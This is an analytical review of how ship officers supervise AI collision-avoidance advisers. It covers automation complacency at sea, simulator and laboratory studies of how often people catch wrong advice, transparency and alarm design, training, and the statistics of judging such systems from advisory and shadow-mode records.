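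The officers had also learned to look for the wrong warning sign. Earlier that year, parts of the ship had sometimes blocked the satellite signals for a few minutes, which made the map on the radar screen jump and set off an alarm. A technician moved the antenna in February, and the jumping largely stopped. The officers then took a steady map to mean a correct one. But the map also stays steady under dead reckoning, and the repair had removed the only form of GPS failure they knew how to recognise. None of them had served on a ship with an integrated bridge before, and the owners had not bought the manufacturer's training course.

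The objection is persuasive for the first day of the voyage, when almost nothing on the bridge looked unusual, but less so for the last three hours. The second officer wrongly told the master that the second buoy had been sighted, and he did not act on what the lookouts reported. Lützhöft and Dekker also accept that the officers monitored the automation less effectively because it had been reliable for so long. Plotting a position from the second receiver would have taken a few minutes, and more than 1,000 passengers were aboard, so the officers probably checked less than the stakes warranted.

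The officers were complacent in the technical sense, but complacency alone does not explain what happened. If the company had only told its officers to be more careful, the next crew would have had the same tiny letters, the same mislabelled data and the same useless safeguard.

Officers still seem to find faults in automated systems hard to spot. Chan (2024) ran two simulator studies, with 50 and 60 participants, for the doctoral thesis *Transition towards autonomous shipping* and found that seafarers had difficulty recognising such faults and working out what was wrong.

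### What the newer systems do

Ordinary ship radar can track other vessels and calculate how close each will pass and when. Newer products add cameras and software that recognises ships, buoys and small boats, including boats that carry no transponder. The Israeli company Orca AI sells one such system as a digital lookout that marks the objects that need the officer's attention.

Other products also propose a manoeuvre. Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), from the Finnish company Wärtsilä, suggests a change of course or speed and draws it on a chart. The officer can ask for alternatives, simulate the suggested manoeuvre to see how the traffic would develop, and then accept or ignore it. AIM calculates all this on the assumption that every other ship keeps its present course and speed.

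AIM's advice also depends on its settings, which include the smallest acceptable passing distance and how long before the closest approach it should act. With a shorter time setting, it suggests acting later, which usually takes a larger turn. Two officers in the same traffic could therefore get different recommendations from the same software if their settings differ.

The collision regulations are hard to turn into software because they require action in ample time and with regard to "good seamanship", which they leave to the judgement of experienced people. A review cited in the main study of AIM found that only 48 per cent of the research on AI for collision avoidance complied with the regulations.

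### Nineteen navigators and a manoeuvre adviser

That study is *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation* (Weber, Aylward and colleagues, 2022), from Chalmers University of Technology. Nineteen Swedish navigators took part, seven of them final-year students and the rest mostly officers, pilots and teachers. They worked in a full-size bridge simulator in groups of three, each in charge of one of three ships that had to avoid each other. Each group completed three different scenarios, some with AIM and some without.

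Before each run, the navigators wrote down what they intended to do and what they expected the other ships to do. Their plans at least roughly matched AIM's first suggestion in 40 of 55 cases (73 per cent). In 42 of 109 cases (39 per cent), the other ship did something they had not expected.

AIM probably changed what the navigator did in 11 of the 29 runs that the researchers could assess, because the ship followed AIM's suggestion instead of the navigator's own plan. Most navigators kept to their plans, but the influence was considerable for a system they had first encountered that day. This influence is hard to measure exactly because navigators also adapt to the traffic. The researchers did not report how often navigators without AIM moved from their plans towards the manoeuvre it would have suggested.

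The researchers did not plant any wrong advice, so the study did not measure how often users catch it. However, AIM made one questionable suggestion when two ships were approaching each other almost head-on, 12 nautical miles apart. The regulations require both ships to turn right in that situation, so that they pass left side to left side. AIM advised one to turn right and the other to turn left, which would have taken both towards the same side and could have created a new risk of collision.

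This advice may not have been wrong. AIM recommended a left turn to a ship that had land on its right and another vessel to overtake. Weber and colleagues point out that a navigator could defend the turn as good seamanship and argue that the head-on rule does not yet apply at 12 miles. Only one participant had considered the manoeuvre. Most people on that ship instead kept to the right of the oncoming vessel's path and expected it to give them enough room, which may itself have broken the regulations. To count wrong recommendations, a researcher would first have to settle cases like this one, on which experienced navigators disagree.

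Some navigators misunderstood the advice. AIM sometimes displayed a full circle as an emergency manoeuvre without labelling it as such, and some participants thought it was an ordinary recommendation. Others were in charge of a ship that had to hold its course under the regulations, and they could not see why AIM was suggesting a turn. The turn was meant for 15 minutes later, if the other ships had failed to keep clear.

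In group interviews, the navigators were generally positive about AIM. One described it as a "buddy" that confirmed his decision. When its first suggestions conflicted with their plans, they quickly dismissed it and some called it dangerous. They were more tolerant of conflicting suggestions that came after ones they agreed with. This fits what Lee and See reported about the order of good and bad experiences.

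### Experiments in which the advice was poor

*Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships* (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, 2023) included poor advice. The participants were seven final-year deck officer students, each with at least two years at sea. They acted as control-centre operators overseeing eight ships, and went to a ship's simulated bridge when its system requested help. They then had at least 60 seconds to judge the system's proposed route. The ship would follow that route unless they intervened, so they were supervising automation more than taking advice.

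Each of the seven students went through eight situations. In four of them, the system proposed a route that was worse than it could have been but would not have caused a collision. The group therefore had 28 chances to correct a poor route, but this paper does not report how many they corrected either. On scales from 0 to 100, their average ratings of the system were 60 for accuracy, 58 for trustworthiness and only 44 for how comfortable they would be relying on it in critical decisions. Two of the seven answered that none of its suggestions had been misleading.

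In one situation, two ships were approaching from the right. The system's route passed behind the first ship and then turned left to leave more room for the second, but participants thought it would cross in front of both. An operator who rejects a route after misreading it may appear to have caught an error.

The only figures for how often people follow wrong advice about avoiding another ship come from a series of experiments by Wickens and other psychologists. *Decision Aiding for Nautical Collision Avoidance* (Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments with an aid that was sometimes wrong. In the first, the aid recommended whichever turn would leave the greatest distance between the ships. In the second, its recommendations also took account of efficiency and the rules of the road. People relied on the aid heavily but not completely. They followed it more readily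 when it agreed with the rules, even if that left somewhat less distance between the ships. Their stated trust in the aid did not closely match their reliance on it.

*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) continued this work with 72 psychology students in one experiment and 56 in another. Each student steered a ship on a computer screen at home. In each of 40 encounters, the aid recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course, and the student had eight seconds to respond. The students knew that the aid was imperfect but not how often it was wrong, and they saw a score after every encounter.

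| Experiment | Turn advice that was wrong | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier study by Wickens's group | 13% | 15% | Not given separately |
| Pharmer and colleagues, first | 12.5% | 32% | 28% |
| Pharmer and colleagues, second | 25% | 43% | 25% |

In the first of the two newer experiments, the students rejected wrong advice only slightly more often than correct advice, and the difference could easily be due to chance. On average, a student rejected about one of the four wrong recommendations (32 per cent) and eight of the 28 correct ones. The students were mostly rejecting advice without being able to tell which of it was wrong, so the catch rate does not show that they could guard against bad advice. In the second experiment, the students could distinguish wrong advice from correct advice to some extent.

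The advice the students rejected often went against the rules they had just learned. Those rules favour passing behind the other ship, which usually means turning right. In the first experiment, the students followed 82 per cent of correct advice to turn right but only 61 per cent of correct advice to turn left. People who check advice against a simple rule will probably find it harder to notice a mistake that obeys the rule.

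The catch rate of 15 per cent is below the 25 to 80 per cent range from the laboratory studies of other tasks, and the rates of 32 and 43 per cent are in its lower half. There are two reasons not to apply these rates to ships. The students had no nautical training and only seconds to decide, while an officer of the watch usually has minutes. It is also doubtful that rejecting the wrong advice made anyone safer. In the second experiment, students who followed the wrong advice passed the other ship at an average distance of 56 to 58 pixels, compared with 21 pixels for those who rejected it. The aid's criteria for turns included efficiency and the rules as well as distance, so a turn classed as wrong may not always have been the more dangerous one.

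### What seafarers expect from an adviser

Seafarers are more open to automation that helps them than to automation that replaces them. Weber and colleagues cite a 2018 survey of almost 1,000 maritime professionals by the Nautilus Federation, a group of seafarers' unions. Of those surveyed, 84 per cent considered automation a threat to jobs, and 85 per cent thought that unmanned, remotely controlled ships threatened safety. But more than 60 per cent believed that automation could make parts of shipping safer if companies introduced it slowly and systematically and put the relationship between people and machines first. These respondents were in effect asking for a staged introduction, but their opinions are not evidence that it would work.

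A more recent survey, *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak and colleagues, 2026), asked specifically about an AI adviser. Researchers in Antwerp showed seafarers and nautical students still images of two traffic situations, one simple and one crowded. The respondents first decided what to do, then saw what a "maritime assistant" recommended and which factors had influenced the recommendation. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of those were captains or officers of the watch.

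The respondents trusted the assistant cautiously. Most disagreed that it was deceptive or unreliable, but they were neutral on whether it deserved their confidence. Trust was about the same in simple and crowded situations, and it did not differ significantly with age or experience at sea. The assistant was always right, so the survey could not show whether respondents would have trusted it less or overruled it after a mistake.

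Most of them also indicated that the assistant had not changed what they intended to do. The Chalmers navigators, by contrast, probably changed their manoeuvre in more than a third of the runs with AIM. The two groups faced different tasks, and someone who has just written down the right answer has no reason to change it. But officers may underestimate how much an adviser influences them, so their survey answers are a poor substitute for a record of what they do.

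In their comments, respondents to the survey by Jirak and colleagues worried that an officer "would stop thinking by himself", that junior officers would never learn to judge traffic, and that a faulty sensor or a false GPS signal would lead to wrong advice. Some expected more distraction and more alarms on the bridge. Several also hoped that the assistant would give young officers confidence. That confidence would be useful when the advice was right, but young officers would also be the least able to tell when it was wrong.

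### Alarms and lookouts in recent accidents

A collision adviser can help only if somebody on the bridge is paying attention to it. In February 2015 the cargo ship Lysblink Seaways ran aground in western Scotland while the only officer on watch was inattentive after drinking. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch found that the alarm for leaving the planned track had been silenced. Nobody had switched on the bridge watch alarm, which alerts others if the officer stops responding.

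In March 2025 the container ship Solong hit the anchored tanker Stena Immaculate off the east coast of England, and one of the Solong's crew died. Investigators found in an interim report that neither ship had a dedicated lookout on the bridge. An electronic lookout could be valuable on such a ship, but it could also make it easier for an owner to justify leaving one officer alone on the bridge.

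Crews can also misread an automated system that is working normally. The New Zealand navy's survey ship Manawanui hit a reef off Samoa in October 2024 and later sank. According to the navy's court of inquiry, the crew did not realise the autopilot was still on. When the ship did not respond to their steering, they thought the thrusters had failed. As on the Royal Majesty, the people in charge were wrong about what mode the equipment was in, but they had minutes to notice the mistake rather than a day and a half.

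These cases show that an alarm designed to catch a watchkeeper's mistake can depend on the same watchkeeper leaving it on. Like the crash reports on cars, they do not show how often people fail to respond.

### What nobody has measured at sea

Nobody seems to have published figures on how often an AI adviser on a ship in normal service recommends a wrong manoeuvre, how often officers notice, and how often they reject good advice. Without those figures, a shipowner cannot tell whether officers make up for an adviser's errors.

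The vendor Orca AI has claimed that ships using its system have fewer close encounters with other vessels. Even if this is correct, it would show at most that officers and the system together keep a greater distance, and the reason could be new routes, quieter traffic or more careful crews. Separating the system's effect from these would require an independent comparison of similar ships on the same routes, with and without the system.

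Avikus, a subsidiary of the South Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai, announced in 2022 that its software had steered the gas carrier Prism Courage for about half of a 20,000-kilometre voyage and had avoided other ships about 100 times. That count does not show how many of the software's choices were poor or whether the officers would have noticed.

A large shipping company could measure the missing catch rate. Suppose an adviser makes five recommendations a day and one in 100 is wrong. Each ship would then receive a wrong recommendation about every 20 days, and a fleet of 20 ships would receive about 100 in 100 days. That is enough to estimate the catch rate to within about ten percentage points. IMO could ask for records of wrong recommendations, and of whether crews caught them, during the experience-building phase of its MASS Code.

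Deciding which recommendations were wrong would take more work. Experienced navigators would have to review recorded traffic without knowing what the officer had done, and they would sometimes disagree. They would also need voyages with enough traffic to test the adviser. One maritime professional told Chan that a ship can sail from Papua New Guinea to Panama on a single course, and a trainee earns 28 days of sea time for little more than looking out of the window. An AI adviser used on that voyage would also have 28 days of service but almost nothing to advise on.

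## Which designs and training help operators catch more errors?

Designers have mostly tried to help operators catch more of a machine's errors through transparency, which means showing them what the system has detected, the reasons for its recommendation and its level of confidence. Transparency works if operators catch more errors without overriding correct advice so often that the gain disappears. Many studies have instead measured outcomes such as how well operators understood the traffic, how hard they felt they were working and whether they liked the display.

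### Transparent displays for ships

In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2023), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues describe a radar screen for people who supervise an automatic collision-avoidance system. It has three layers:

- The decision: the ship's planned track for the next 18 minutes and the coming turn, for example 12 degrees to the right.
- The analysis: the most dangerous ship in red, another relevant one in orange, and the directions in which the ship has room to turn.
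- The inputs: every object the system has detected and the state of its sensors.

The decision comes first because a supervisor probably needs to know whether the system will avoid a collision before asking how it reached its plan.

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (2024), the group then tested transparency on 34 navigators, who had to interpret what such a system was doing in simple and complex traffic. Transparency improved their situation awareness without adding to their mental workload, and it helped in complex traffic, but the researchers advised caution where time is short. Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, also reports an effect on task performance.

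None of these results measures the share of system errors that navigators caught. The 70 traffic situations the group developed for the experiment left out bad weather and technical failures, so navigators had little opportunity to notice when a system had misread its surroundings.

*Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulator study from UiT, the university in Tromsø. It tested several transparency layers on nautical students and licensed navigators, and measured their situation awareness and satisfaction. Participants preferred the layers that helped them predict what would happen next, but the layers did not improve every aspect of their awareness. Participants also tended to make decisions passively, which could mean they catch fewer errors.

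An earlier review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), covers 17 experiments, most of them on military tasks. It found that transparency had a promising effect on situation awareness and performance, usually without extra workload, when people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it. But 12 of the experiments used people without expertise in the task, and in six the participants only watched the machine and had nothing to correct.

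### What happens when the advice is wrong

Experiments in which some of the advice was wrong have produced mixed results on transparency. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, people chose between plans for unmanned vehicles. They performed better with a more transparent display and took no longer. However, the software was wrong in three of every eight missions, so they had good reason to check it each time.

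*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a larger experiment with a similar task, in which 131 students each completed 200 missions with advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. In half of the missions, the display also included a chart of how the software had scored each vehicle, so any factor the software had overlooked was missing from the chart. With the chart, students rejected correct advice less often but caught no more of the wrong advice. They also decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the software more.

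That result is still useful, because operators of a good machine can add more errors by wrongly overriding it than they remove. But it isn't evidence that transparency helps people catch the machine's errors.

Professionals have not consistently done better with transparent automation. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson found that transparency helped licensed nuclear operators when the automation controlled individual components, but not when it carried out whole procedures. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that operators with extra displays of what the procedure software was doing detected fewer deviations in the plant and verified less information.

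*When Transparency Fails* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2022) tested a simpler form of transparency, a percentage showing how confident a ship's collision-avoidance aid was in its advice. In Pharmer and colleagues' fuller report on the 56 students who took part, those who saw the percentage caught 39 per cent of the wrong advice, while those who did not see it caught 49 per cent. The rates of false overrides, where students rejected correct advice, were about 24 and 26 per cent respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

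### When an explanation persuades and when it helps

An adviser's explanation usually comes from the same data as its recommendation. If the cameras missed a fishing boat, the explanation omits it too, and the officer sees a consistent account of a dangerous ship, a sensible turn and a clear new course.

Suppose that 1 recommendation in 100 is wrong, and that the explanation looks convincing for 95 per cent of correct recommendations and 90 per cent of wrong ones. A recommendation with a convincing explanation then has a 0.95 per cent chance of being wrong, only slightly below the original 1 per cent. An officer who feels much surer after reading the explanation, and so doesn't look out of the window, is worse off than without it.

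An explanation makes checking easier when it contains a claim that the officer can compare with independent evidence. If the display marks every boat the system has detected, an officer who sees an unmarked boat has found an error within seconds, without working out a turn. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with an imperfect AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and reading the explanation took less effort than solving the maze.

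The benefit of explaining advice also depends on what operators already know. Wright (2016), in *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, ran two experiments in which people supervised a convoy while software recommended changes of route. Some explanation made people less likely to accept bad recommendations when they knew nothing else about the recommended route, but it made little difference when they had full information about both routes. In both experiments, adding details that were hard to interpret made people more complacent.

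An explanation is also of little use to someone who can't act on it. *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems* (van de Merwe, 2023), a set of slides for a Norwegian human factors forum, lists as one limit that transparency has little effect without a means of control.

### Showing how sure the system is

Confidence ratings are supposed to direct the operator's checking to the advice that is most likely to be wrong. The ratings that Pharmer and colleagues used were a poor guide to this, which may partly explain why they did not help:

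| Confidence rating | Advice that was right | Advice that students followed, with or without ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 65–69% | 59% | 64% |
| 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| 75–80% | 100% | 81% |

The aid's accuracy varied by 41 percentage points, but its ratings varied by no more than 15. Advice rated 77 per cent was never wrong, but a student who saw that rating had no way of knowing this.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, students who saw confidence labels did no better overall than students without them. About half of the students saw the labels, and they knew that "highly confident" meant 90 per cent and "somewhat confident" meant 60 per cent. They caught more wrong advice when confidence was low, but they also rejected more correct advice, decided more slowly and reported more workload.

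Pilots did benefit in a 2006 experiment on icing by McGuirl and Sarter, which the same paper describes. Those who saw the aid's current confidence were less likely to follow its wrong advice than those who knew only its overall reliability. Many rejected all low-confidence advice. This was sensible because such advice was right only 25 per cent of the time, but it would have been a mistake for the students, whose low-confidence advice was right 60 per cent of the time and who had only one alternative. A confidence label saves the operator work only if it separates advice that is nearly always right from advice that is usually wrong, and few developers will want to release a system that often gives advice that is usually wrong.

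### Graded alarms

A graded alarm applies the same idea to warnings by using different signals for probable and possible danger. The collision alarm in the earlier example sounds 590 times in 10,000 encounters, and 95 of those alarms are true. Suppose the designer splits them into 120 red alarms, of which 80 are true, and 470 amber ones, of which 15 are true. A red alarm is then true two times in three, so an officer has good reason to respond at once. An amber alarm is true about 3 per cent of the time and warrants only a quick look at the radar.

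Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) tested graded and ordinary alarms on participants who also had another task to do. With graded alarms, participants followed warnings more often and did better at both tasks. They did best when they could also check an alarm against the raw data. Graded alarms help mainly because operators dismiss fewer true warnings and waste less time on false ones. In the example, grading doesn't help with the five dangerous encounters that set off no alarm, and an officer who learns to ignore amber alarms will miss another 15.

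### Asking for the operator's own judgement first

A system can hide its recommendation until the operator has entered a decision. This makes the operator look at the evidence first and gives them their own decision to compare with the advice.

Buçinca and colleagues tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with two other designs that made it harder to accept advice quickly. One made people wait for the advice, and the other showed it only on request. In an online experiment with 199 people who judged the nutritional content of meals, the three designs together reduced over-reliance on wrong advice compared with ordinary explanations. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so anyone choosing a design by satisfaction alone would probably have rejected them.

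On a ship, the officer has to do the whole task before seeing the advice, which may take a minute or more. The officer's plan will also often differ from the advice. In 27 per cent of cases, the Chalmers navigators' plans did not even roughly match the AIM software's first suggestion. If an adviser is wrong once in 100 times, most such disagreements will be between two acceptable turns. An officer who always prefers their own plan will make many false overrides, so the procedure should treat disagreement as a reason to look again, not to reject the advice.

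### Training with real failures

The best evidence for failure training is the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, in which students who saw an early wrong diagnosis from the aid had a higher catch rate later (95 against 80 per cent). With 44 students in each group, the true gain could be between about 3 and 29 percentage points. In an earlier experiment with 24 participants, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found that those who had experienced failures in training checked the aid more thoroughly afterwards, although some still checked too little.

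The training probably works only if trainees have to correct the failure themselves. In the Volvo experiment, drivers did not become more careful after the car drifted out of its lane and then steered itself back. The training takes simulator time, and it may make some people so wary that they override the system when it is right. It is also unclear how long the effect lasts, since Manzey's students faced the final error on the same day as their training.

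For ships, *A Bridge Crew's AI Alert Must Become a Judgment Drill* (Tsipursky) proposes an exercise in which an AI watchkeeping tool gives a reassuring summary and the instructor then supplies a conflicting observation from another source. The trainee has to explain what the summary claims, which observations would confirm or contradict it, what remains unknown, and when to call the master. This is an opinion article with no measured effect, but trainees would be practising the right skill, because officers don't learn how to check the system just by being warned that it can be wrong.

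### Planting known errors

Airport baggage screeners also look for things that almost never appear. Many airports therefore use software that inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and then tells the screener that the weapon was artificial. This practice, called threat image projection, gives screeners regular targets and lets their employer measure each screener's detection rate.

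Laboratory work suggests that practice with frequent errors might help operators catch rare ones. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 in 100 did. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people detect rare ones afterwards. This was mostly because people became more willing to report a target, so false alarms also rose.

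The same trade-off would arise with an adviser. In the earlier example, where a faint radar echo contradicts the advice, the chance of an error was less than 2 per cent if the adviser was wrong once in 1,000 times. If the company also plants one error in every 100 recommendations, the chance rises to about 15 per cent, which makes a check worth the officer's time. But most of the echoes would still be rain and waves, so the officer would also spend more time doubting good advice.

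Testing officers by planting a wrong turn in real traffic could cause an accident. A safer test would be to remove the software's mark from a distant boat that poses no danger, record whether the officer reports the missing mark, and restore it after a minute. Even then, an officer might mistake a real error for a test and wait for the software to correct it. The tests also have to include fog and heavy traffic, or they will probably overstate how often officers catch errors.

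### Watching the driver

Driver monitoring uses a camera or a steering-wheel sensor to detect inattention and warns the driver. In the Volvo experiments, such reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but some drivers still hit the obstacle. The experiments can't show how many crashes the reminders prevented, because every driver without reminders had a car that braked by itself.

In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot and received almost 4,000 attention warnings. They typically responded within about three seconds, mostly by nudging the wheel. The warnings were effective at getting drivers to give the response the car measured, but that response was not the same as paying attention to the road.

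Ships use a bridge watch alarm, which the officer must reset every 3 to 12 minutes. It is good protection against an officer who has fallen asleep, but an awake officer can reset it without looking at the sea. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) proposes a more ambitious system for remote ship operators, which would estimate the operator's state and adjust how much it explains. The system has not yet been shown to help operators catch more errors.

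### Regular manual practice

Doing a task by hand for a short time can make people better at supervising its automation afterwards. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had participants watch an automated engine display while they did two other flight tasks. All groups detected few of the automation's failures at first. Some participants then ran the engine task by hand for ten minutes, and after it returned to automatic control they detected significantly more failures than those who had never taken over. Participants had no advice to accept or reject, so the experiment did not measure how often people wrongly override correct advice.

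Practice also protects skills, but it has to include the mental work as well as manual control. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. An officer who steers by hand while the adviser chooses the course is therefore practising the less useful part of the job. Working out a crossing without the adviser takes a few minutes and adds some workload, and is best done in light traffic, where a mistake is easy to correct.

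### An illustration: one watch with an AI lookout

The following routine for a four-hour daytime watch in coastal waters is an invented illustration and has not been tested. The AI lookout marks other vessels and sometimes recommends a turn. The most important independent check is for vessels the AI has missed, because it gives no recommendation about them to examine.

How often the officer must check depends on the time available to respond. Suppose a small boat becomes visible at three nautical miles and the two vessels are closing at 12 knots, so they would meet in 15 minutes. If the officer needs two minutes to choose a turn and the ship needs three to get clear, the officer must notice the boat within ten minutes of its coming into view, which requires a full scan at least every ten minutes.

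| When | What the officer does | Minutes per watch |
|---|---|---|
| At handover | Scans by eye and radar, names the vessels that matter, then turns on the AI's marks; checks the ship's position against a second source | 5 |
| Every 10 minutes (23 times) | Scans for 90 seconds with the marks hidden, then compares for 30 seconds | 46 |
| Every hour (3 times) | Checks the position against radar bearings and distances to land | 6 |
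| At each recommended turn (4 times) | Chooses a turn before seeing the advice, then compares the two and looks along the new course | 6 |
| Once, in light traffic | Works out a crossing by hand | 3 |
| Total | | 66 |

The routine takes 66 minutes, just over a quarter of the watch. About 35 of those minutes are scanning that the officer should do anyway, since Rule 5 of the collision regulations requires a proper lookout by sight, hearing and all other available means. The comparisons and other checks take about half an hour. If an owner bought an AI lookout to free the officer for paperwork, the officer would have to spend much of the freed time on the routine.

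The alarms stay on even while the marks are hidden. If a recommendation arrives with less than five minutes to spare, the officer should skip the first judgement and check only whether the proposed turn is clear.

In fog, the routine fails because the officer sees other boats too late. If the officer can see only half a mile, a boat closing at 12 knots arrives in two and a half minutes, half the time the officer and ship need. Scanning more often can't make up the difference. Slowing down until the closing speed is 6 knots would give them exactly the five minutes they need.

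## When does an advisory stage show that a system is ready to act alone?

An officer who carefully checks an AI lookout makes the ship safer but also makes the software harder to judge. If the officer spots every boat that the software misses, the watch ends without incident, just as it would have with better software. A good advisory record might show that officers trust the software, that the two are safe together, or that the software would be safe alone. An owner must show the last of these to justify removing the officer.

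Officers' trust is the easiest thing to show, through a survey or a high acceptance rate, but officers can come to trust a poor adviser during an uneventful year. Records of accidents and near misses are better evidence, but they measure how well the officers and the adviser perform together. Suppose adviser A gives wrong advice 5 per cent of the time and its officers catch 90 per cent of the errors, while adviser B gives wrong advice 1 per cent of the time and its officers catch half. In both cases, 5 wrong recommendations in 1,000 get through, so the safety records would look alike. Without officers, A would make 50 wrong choices in 1,000 and B would make 10.

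Officers who are good at judging a system's recommendations may not be as good at catching its errors when they supervise it, so a move from advice to supervised automation requires a separate measurement of how many errors they catch.

### What override logs leave out

The log of recommendations that officers rejected is the obvious evidence about the machine itself, but it can miss many of the machine's errors. In a hypothetical example, an adviser makes 10,000 recommendations and officers override 200. Experienced navigators then review all 10,000 and find 50 wrong recommendations among the 200 that officers overrode and 49 among the 9,800 they accepted.

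| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Accepted | 49 | 9,751 | 9,800 |
| Total | 99 | 9,901 | 10,000 |

The true error rate is about 1 per cent, and the officers caught 50 of the 99 errors, a catch rate of about 51 per cent. A developer who reviewed only the overrides would put the error rate at 0.5 per cent, and one who counted every override as an error would put it at 2 per cent. Neither could calculate the catch rate without knowing how many errors the officers accepted.

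Trends in the log are just as ambiguous. If officers override only 100 of the next 10,000 recommendations, and 25 of those 100 recommendations were wrong, the adviser may be making half as many errors as before, or it may be making the same number while the officers catch half as many.

Road testing has the same problem. California has published the number of times safety drivers took over from automated cars. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that takeover counts are useful for planning tests but do not measure safety. Drivers sometimes take over needlessly because they lack confidence in the car or find the ride uncomfortable. At other times neither the driver nor the car detects a danger, and they avoid a crash by luck. Better software probably also makes drivers less able to notice when they should intervene. A company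 that wants a low takeover rate can achieve it without making the car safer.

### Shadow mode and blind review

A blind review can show whether the advice that officers accepted was sound. Reviewers see the recorded traffic up to the moment of the recommendation and judge the proposed turn without knowing whether the officer accepted it or how the encounter ended. If they knew that the ships had passed safely, they might approve a turn that had worked only by luck.

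At five minutes each, reviewing 9,800 recommendations would take more than 800 hours, so most companies would review a sample. A random sample of 1,000 might contain only five wrong recommendations. That suggests 49 among all 9,800, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 16 to 114, so the catch rate could be from 30 to 76 per cent. Reviewers can get a more precise estimate in the same hours by sampling more heavily from fog and dense traffic and correcting for this in the calculation.

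Shadow mode means running the system on live data without letting it advise or act. The software records what it would have done, and reviewers later compare that with what the officer did. The officer never sees the software's choice, so it can't influence the officer's decision. The Heathrow runway trial worked roughly like this. A company can also run a new version in shadow mode while crews use the approved one.

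Reviewers should not treat the officer's decision as the right answer. They also have to include some cases in which the officer and the machine agreed, since both may have missed the same boat. The review needs information from outside the ship, such as shore radar, because a boat that none of the ship's sensors detected will not appear in the recording.

Neither method can show how other traffic would have reacted to the machine's choice. If the machine would have turned left and the officer turned right, the recording shows only how the other captain responded to the right turn. Developers can use simulation to estimate the missing reaction. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) describes how developers work out what a car would have done if its safety driver had not intervened. Waymo also estimates crash rates from both real events and simulated alternatives, according to *Determining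 Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025). But a simulated captain behaves as the programmers expect, and in the Chalmers experiment even experienced navigators often failed to predict what the other ship would do.

Shadow mode has a related weakness that more data of the same kind would not fix, because the machine always starts from a situation that a human created. If an officer alters course early, the ship may never enter the tight spots the machine would have steered it into, so nobody finds out how the machine would have handled them. Only simulation, or trials in which the machine has control and a trained crew stands by, can test a whole sequence of its choices.

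### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose that a system has a probability p of making a dangerous choice in each encounter, and that encounters are independent. The chance of n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives, when p is small,

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n clean encounters, 3/n is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, a clean run of that length would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

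A ship with five encounters a day has 1,825 a year, so one year without a dangerous choice puts the upper bound on the rate of such choices at about 1 in 600 encounters. Twenty such ships have 36,500 encounters a year, and if none involves a dangerous choice, the bound falls to about 1 in 12,000. At that rate, the system on each ship could still make a dangerous choice about every seven years. To show that the rate is below one per 100 ship-years, an owner needs 300 ship-years without a dangerous choice, which would take the 20 ships 15 years.

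The bound is much weaker for hard encounters, which matter most. If 1 encounter in 500 is hard, the fleet meets only 73 of them in its clean year, and the system could still fail in 4 per cent of those. Encounters are also not fully independent. For example, ships that pass the same fishing fleet every morning are partly repeating the same test.

For cars, Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to US accident rates:

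| Outcome | Human drivers, per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The figures in the last column allow for failures during the test and give it an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove before release, by test driving alone, that their cars cause fewer deaths.

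Fleets are now much larger. Waymo has about 4,000 cars, according to Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026), and on the same assumptions they could drive 275 million miles in about four months. However, most of those miles come after the company has removed the driver, so they can only show in hindsight whether that decision was justified.

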